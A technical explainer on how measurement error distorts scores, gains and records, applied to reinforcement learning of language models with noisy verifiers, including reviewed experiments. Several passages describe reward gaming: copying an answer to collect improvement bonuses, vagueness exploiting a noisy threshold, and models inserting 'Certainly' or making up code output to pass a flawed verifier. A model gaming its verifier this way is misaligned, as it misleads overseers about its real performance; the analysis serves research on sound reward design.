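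A gain score can have zero reliability and still show that a group has improved. If every pupil's true gain is 2 points, the measured gains differ only because of error, but their average over enough pupils will be close to 2. *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (1989) warns against overstating this point, because the power of a test for improvement still depends on the reliability of the two original scores.

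### How many trials a small gain needs

Suppose a model's true pass rate rises by 2 percentage points, from 49% to 51%. A single trial near a 50% pass rate has a variance of about 0.25. With $n$ independent trials before and $n$ after, the measured gain has a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25/n}$. For the true gain to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual standard for statistical significance, we need

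$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}} = 0.02, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 0.5\left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}800$$

That means about 4,800 trials before and 4,800 after. Even then, the measured gain would fall below the standard half the time by chance. An 80% chance of detecting the gain takes about 9,800 trials on each side. Estimating a single pass rate to within 2 points takes only 2,400 trials in all.

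With eight attempts before and eight after, the measured change has a standard error of 25 points, so it is mostly luck. Even the tests used to compare rewards may be too small. The correction bonus in SCoRe raised final accuracy by 1.8 points on 500 problems. If the results with and without the bonus were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 3 points, although testing both models on the same problems probably makes it smaller.

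### Unlucky first scores

A very low score is usually partly bad luck, so the next score tends to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose students average 50 on a test with a reliability of 0.8. A student who scores 30 has an expected true level of 50 − 0.8 × 20 = 34. Even if nobody learns anything before the next test, that student will gain 4 points on average, and a student who first scored 70 will lose 4.

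Cronbach and Furby warned that choosing people by their raw gains favours those with low first scores. They preferred to predict each person's final score from the first score and other available information, then look for people who did better than predicted. This removes the unfair advantage but also discards any real progress that the first score predicts.

A tutor allowed to choose students could exploit this effect by picking those with the worst first scores. A similar false gain can arise when a model revises its own answer. Suppose a verifier randomly rejects 10% of correct answers, and a model writes a correct answer and then copies it. In 9% of cases (0.1 × 0.9), the verifier rejects the first copy and accepts the second, so the model seems to have corrected a mistake. Equally often, it seems to have spoiled a correct answer. A signed reward therefore averages zero, but a bonus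 given only for improvement rewards copying 9% of the time. These false corrections and false declines don't occur if the verifier always gives the same verdict on identical answers.

### Scores near a threshold

If an output has true level $L$ and the measurement error has standard deviation $\sigma$, its chance of reaching a threshold $T$ is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\left(\frac{L - T}{\sigma}\right)$$

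Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The table uses a threshold of 70 and an error of 5 points.

| True level | Chance of passing | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 2% |
| 65 | 16% | 16% |
| 69 | 42% | 42% |
| 71 | 58% | 42% |
| 75 | 84% | 16% |
| 80 | 98% | 2% |

A verifier's mistakes are concentrated near the threshold, so one that looks accurate on a mix of very good and very bad answers may do much worse on a model whose answers are mostly borderline.

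Measurement error also turns the sharp step in reward at the threshold into a slope. Improving from 65 to 66 would earn nothing if scores were exact, but with error it raises the chance of passing from 16% to 21%, so the model can learn from improvements that leave its true score below the threshold.

A noisy threshold can also reward answers that are hard to judge. If vague writing doubled the error to 10 points, an answer with a true level of 65 would pass 31% of the time instead of 16%. Vagueness would make an answer with a true level above the threshold pass less often, so only a model that usually falls short would benefit from it.

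### Lucky records

If a designer scores ten equally good programs, the highest score will be, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations of measurement error above their true level. With a true level of 70 and a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten scores averages 77.7 and the best of 100 averages 82.5. New records also keep appearing without any progress, since an eleventh equally good program has a one in 11 chance of beating the first ten.

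A lucky record can also hide real progress. A new program with a true level of 74 is 4 points better than the others, but a single score has only a 23% chance of beating the record of 77.7. An agent rewarded only for new records would usually earn nothing for this program. A moving threshold set at a percentile of many recent scores is much less sensitive to one lucky result.

When the programs differ in quality, a high score reflects both that quality and luck. If their true levels and the measurement errors each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten scores will be, on average, about 10.9 points above the mean. About half of that lead is luck, so the winning program would score about 5.4 points lower on a new test, on average.

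### When errors average out

Measurement error that averages zero for every answer does not change the average policy gradient when the reward is the level or a signed gain. It makes each update less accurate but largely cancels over many updates. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so its average gradient is only approximately unchanged.

A scoring bias towards some kinds of answers doesn't average out over time. If a judge gives 3 extra points to confident answers, training makes the model more confident.

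A bias that changes during training also distorts gains. If a judge overrates a model's early answers by 3 points and its later ones by 8, the measured gain is 5 points too high. Such biases can grow as models improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, a verifier rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

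More updates also don't remove the distortion caused by applying a cutoff or a maximum to a noisy score. In the first example, the unchanged program earns an average of 7.7 points for new records over ten scores. Repeating the experiment a thousand times would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

Random mistakes in a pass-or-fail verdict are easier to handle. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the average noisy reward as

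$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R^*] = (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0$$

Here $R^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\rho_0$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and $\rho_1$ is the chance that it rejects a correct one. If these chances are 0.1 and 0.2, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.1 and correct ones 0.8. The gap between them, called $J$, shrinks from 1 to 0.7, which weakens the training signal without changing its average direction.

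### Experiments with noisy verifiers

Most experiments with noisy verifiers use pass-or-fail rewards, so they provide little direct evidence about rewards for gains or records. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors slow learning when $J$ is positive, stop it when $J$ is zero and make the model worse when $J$ is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that its experiments on Python problems broadly matched this prediction, though accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. With $J$ at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can also make the final result depend on $J$.

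The effect varies greatly between models. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although $J$ was still 0.4.

Errors can do much more damage when they follow a pattern that a model can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimal numbers and introduced different kinds of verifier error. Random errors mainly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also caused a delay, because the model learned to avoid that format.

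When the verifier accepted near misses, the model stopped improving early. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so rewards differed little. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer could make performance collapse, even though the verifier made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides. One explanation is that one-sided errors train the model to shift its answers away from the correct one.

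Egashira and colleagues also made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to reasoning that was mostly sound, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct verifier. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, since accuracy could collapse even when the verifier made very few mistakes at first.

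Wrong answer keys also cause errors that repetition can't average out, because the verifier rewards the same wrong answer each time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a set of supposedly wrong answers that earlier researchers had used to argue that models tolerate bad labels. They removed 16.4% of the examples, mostly because the answers were correct. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower after training on the remaining wrong answers than after training on correct ones, and about the same as after rewarding only the answer format. Across five benchmarks, the average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

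They found similar harm from real mistakes in a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Other results are more encouraging. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that replacing up to 30% of the correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer usually made little difference. Some models tolerated 70% wrong labels on mathematics and science, while others did worse at 50%. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) notes that training can reinforce a wrong label only if the model sometimes produces that answer. Otherwise, every sampled answer is marked wrong and the group gives no training signal.

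Cai and colleagues corrected the update instead of the verifier. Their more stable method gives each accepted answer a weight of $\rho_1$ and each rejected answer a weight of $\rho_1 - 1$. In the earlier example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, so correct answers have an average weight of zero and wrong answers −0.7, and training makes wrong answers less likely. The method has to set these weights after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel the correction.

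In one test, the verifier's error rate depended on the answer's format, and identical answers always received the same verdict. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training on the corrected rewards raised it to 31.9%. The simple theory would not have predicted the fall, since $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format.

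The gains were smaller with real verifiers. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.1% when a rule-based checker provided the rewards and 29.6% when a language model judged the answers. Using the language model only to estimate how often the checker rejected correct answers, then correcting for those errors, raised the average to 43.1%.

A model's measured score can also improve without a useful reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. A comparison run with random rewards shows how much of a gain would have happened without a useful reward.

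### Reducing the error

The simplest remedy is to score each output several times and average the results. Averaging four independent scores halves the standard deviation of the error, and scoring the earlier and later outputs twice each makes the measured gain as precise as a single score. Averaging helps less when the scores share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

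Testing the same tasks before and after training means that the two scores can't differ because one set of tasks was harder. Suppose training fixes 6% of tasks and breaks 4%, for a gain of 2 points. The variance of the measured gain is then about $0.10/n$ instead of $0.50/n$, so about 960 tasks, each tried once before and once after, give the same precision as the earlier 4,800 trials on each side.

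Using the same random seeds for both measurements can also reduce the error in the gain. If each score has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the two errors have a correlation of $r$, the error variance of the gain is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, so a correlation of 0.5 makes the gain as precise as a single score. The benefit shrinks if training changes the model so much that the same seed leads to a completely different answer. A change may also happen to suit the chosen seeds, so the final test should use new ones.

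When a program sets a record, the designer should score it again and discard the score that set the record. In the earlier example, the lucky program with a score of 77.7 would average 70 when scored again. Averaging the old and new scores would give 73.8, which keeps half of the original error. When a challenger appears, scoring both programs again gives a fairer comparison.

The designer can also require a minimum margin before counting an improvement. With one score before and one after, and an error of 5 points in each, a margin of 11.6 points limits false improvements to 5%. But a true gain of 5 points would then pass only 17% of the time. Averaging 16 scores before and 16 after reduces the margin to 2.9 points and raises that chance to 88%.

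A margin is useful for deciding whether to replace a record or award a one-off bonus. A signed improvement reward doesn't need one because false gains and losses cancel on average. Adding a margin would also withhold the reward for small but real improvements.
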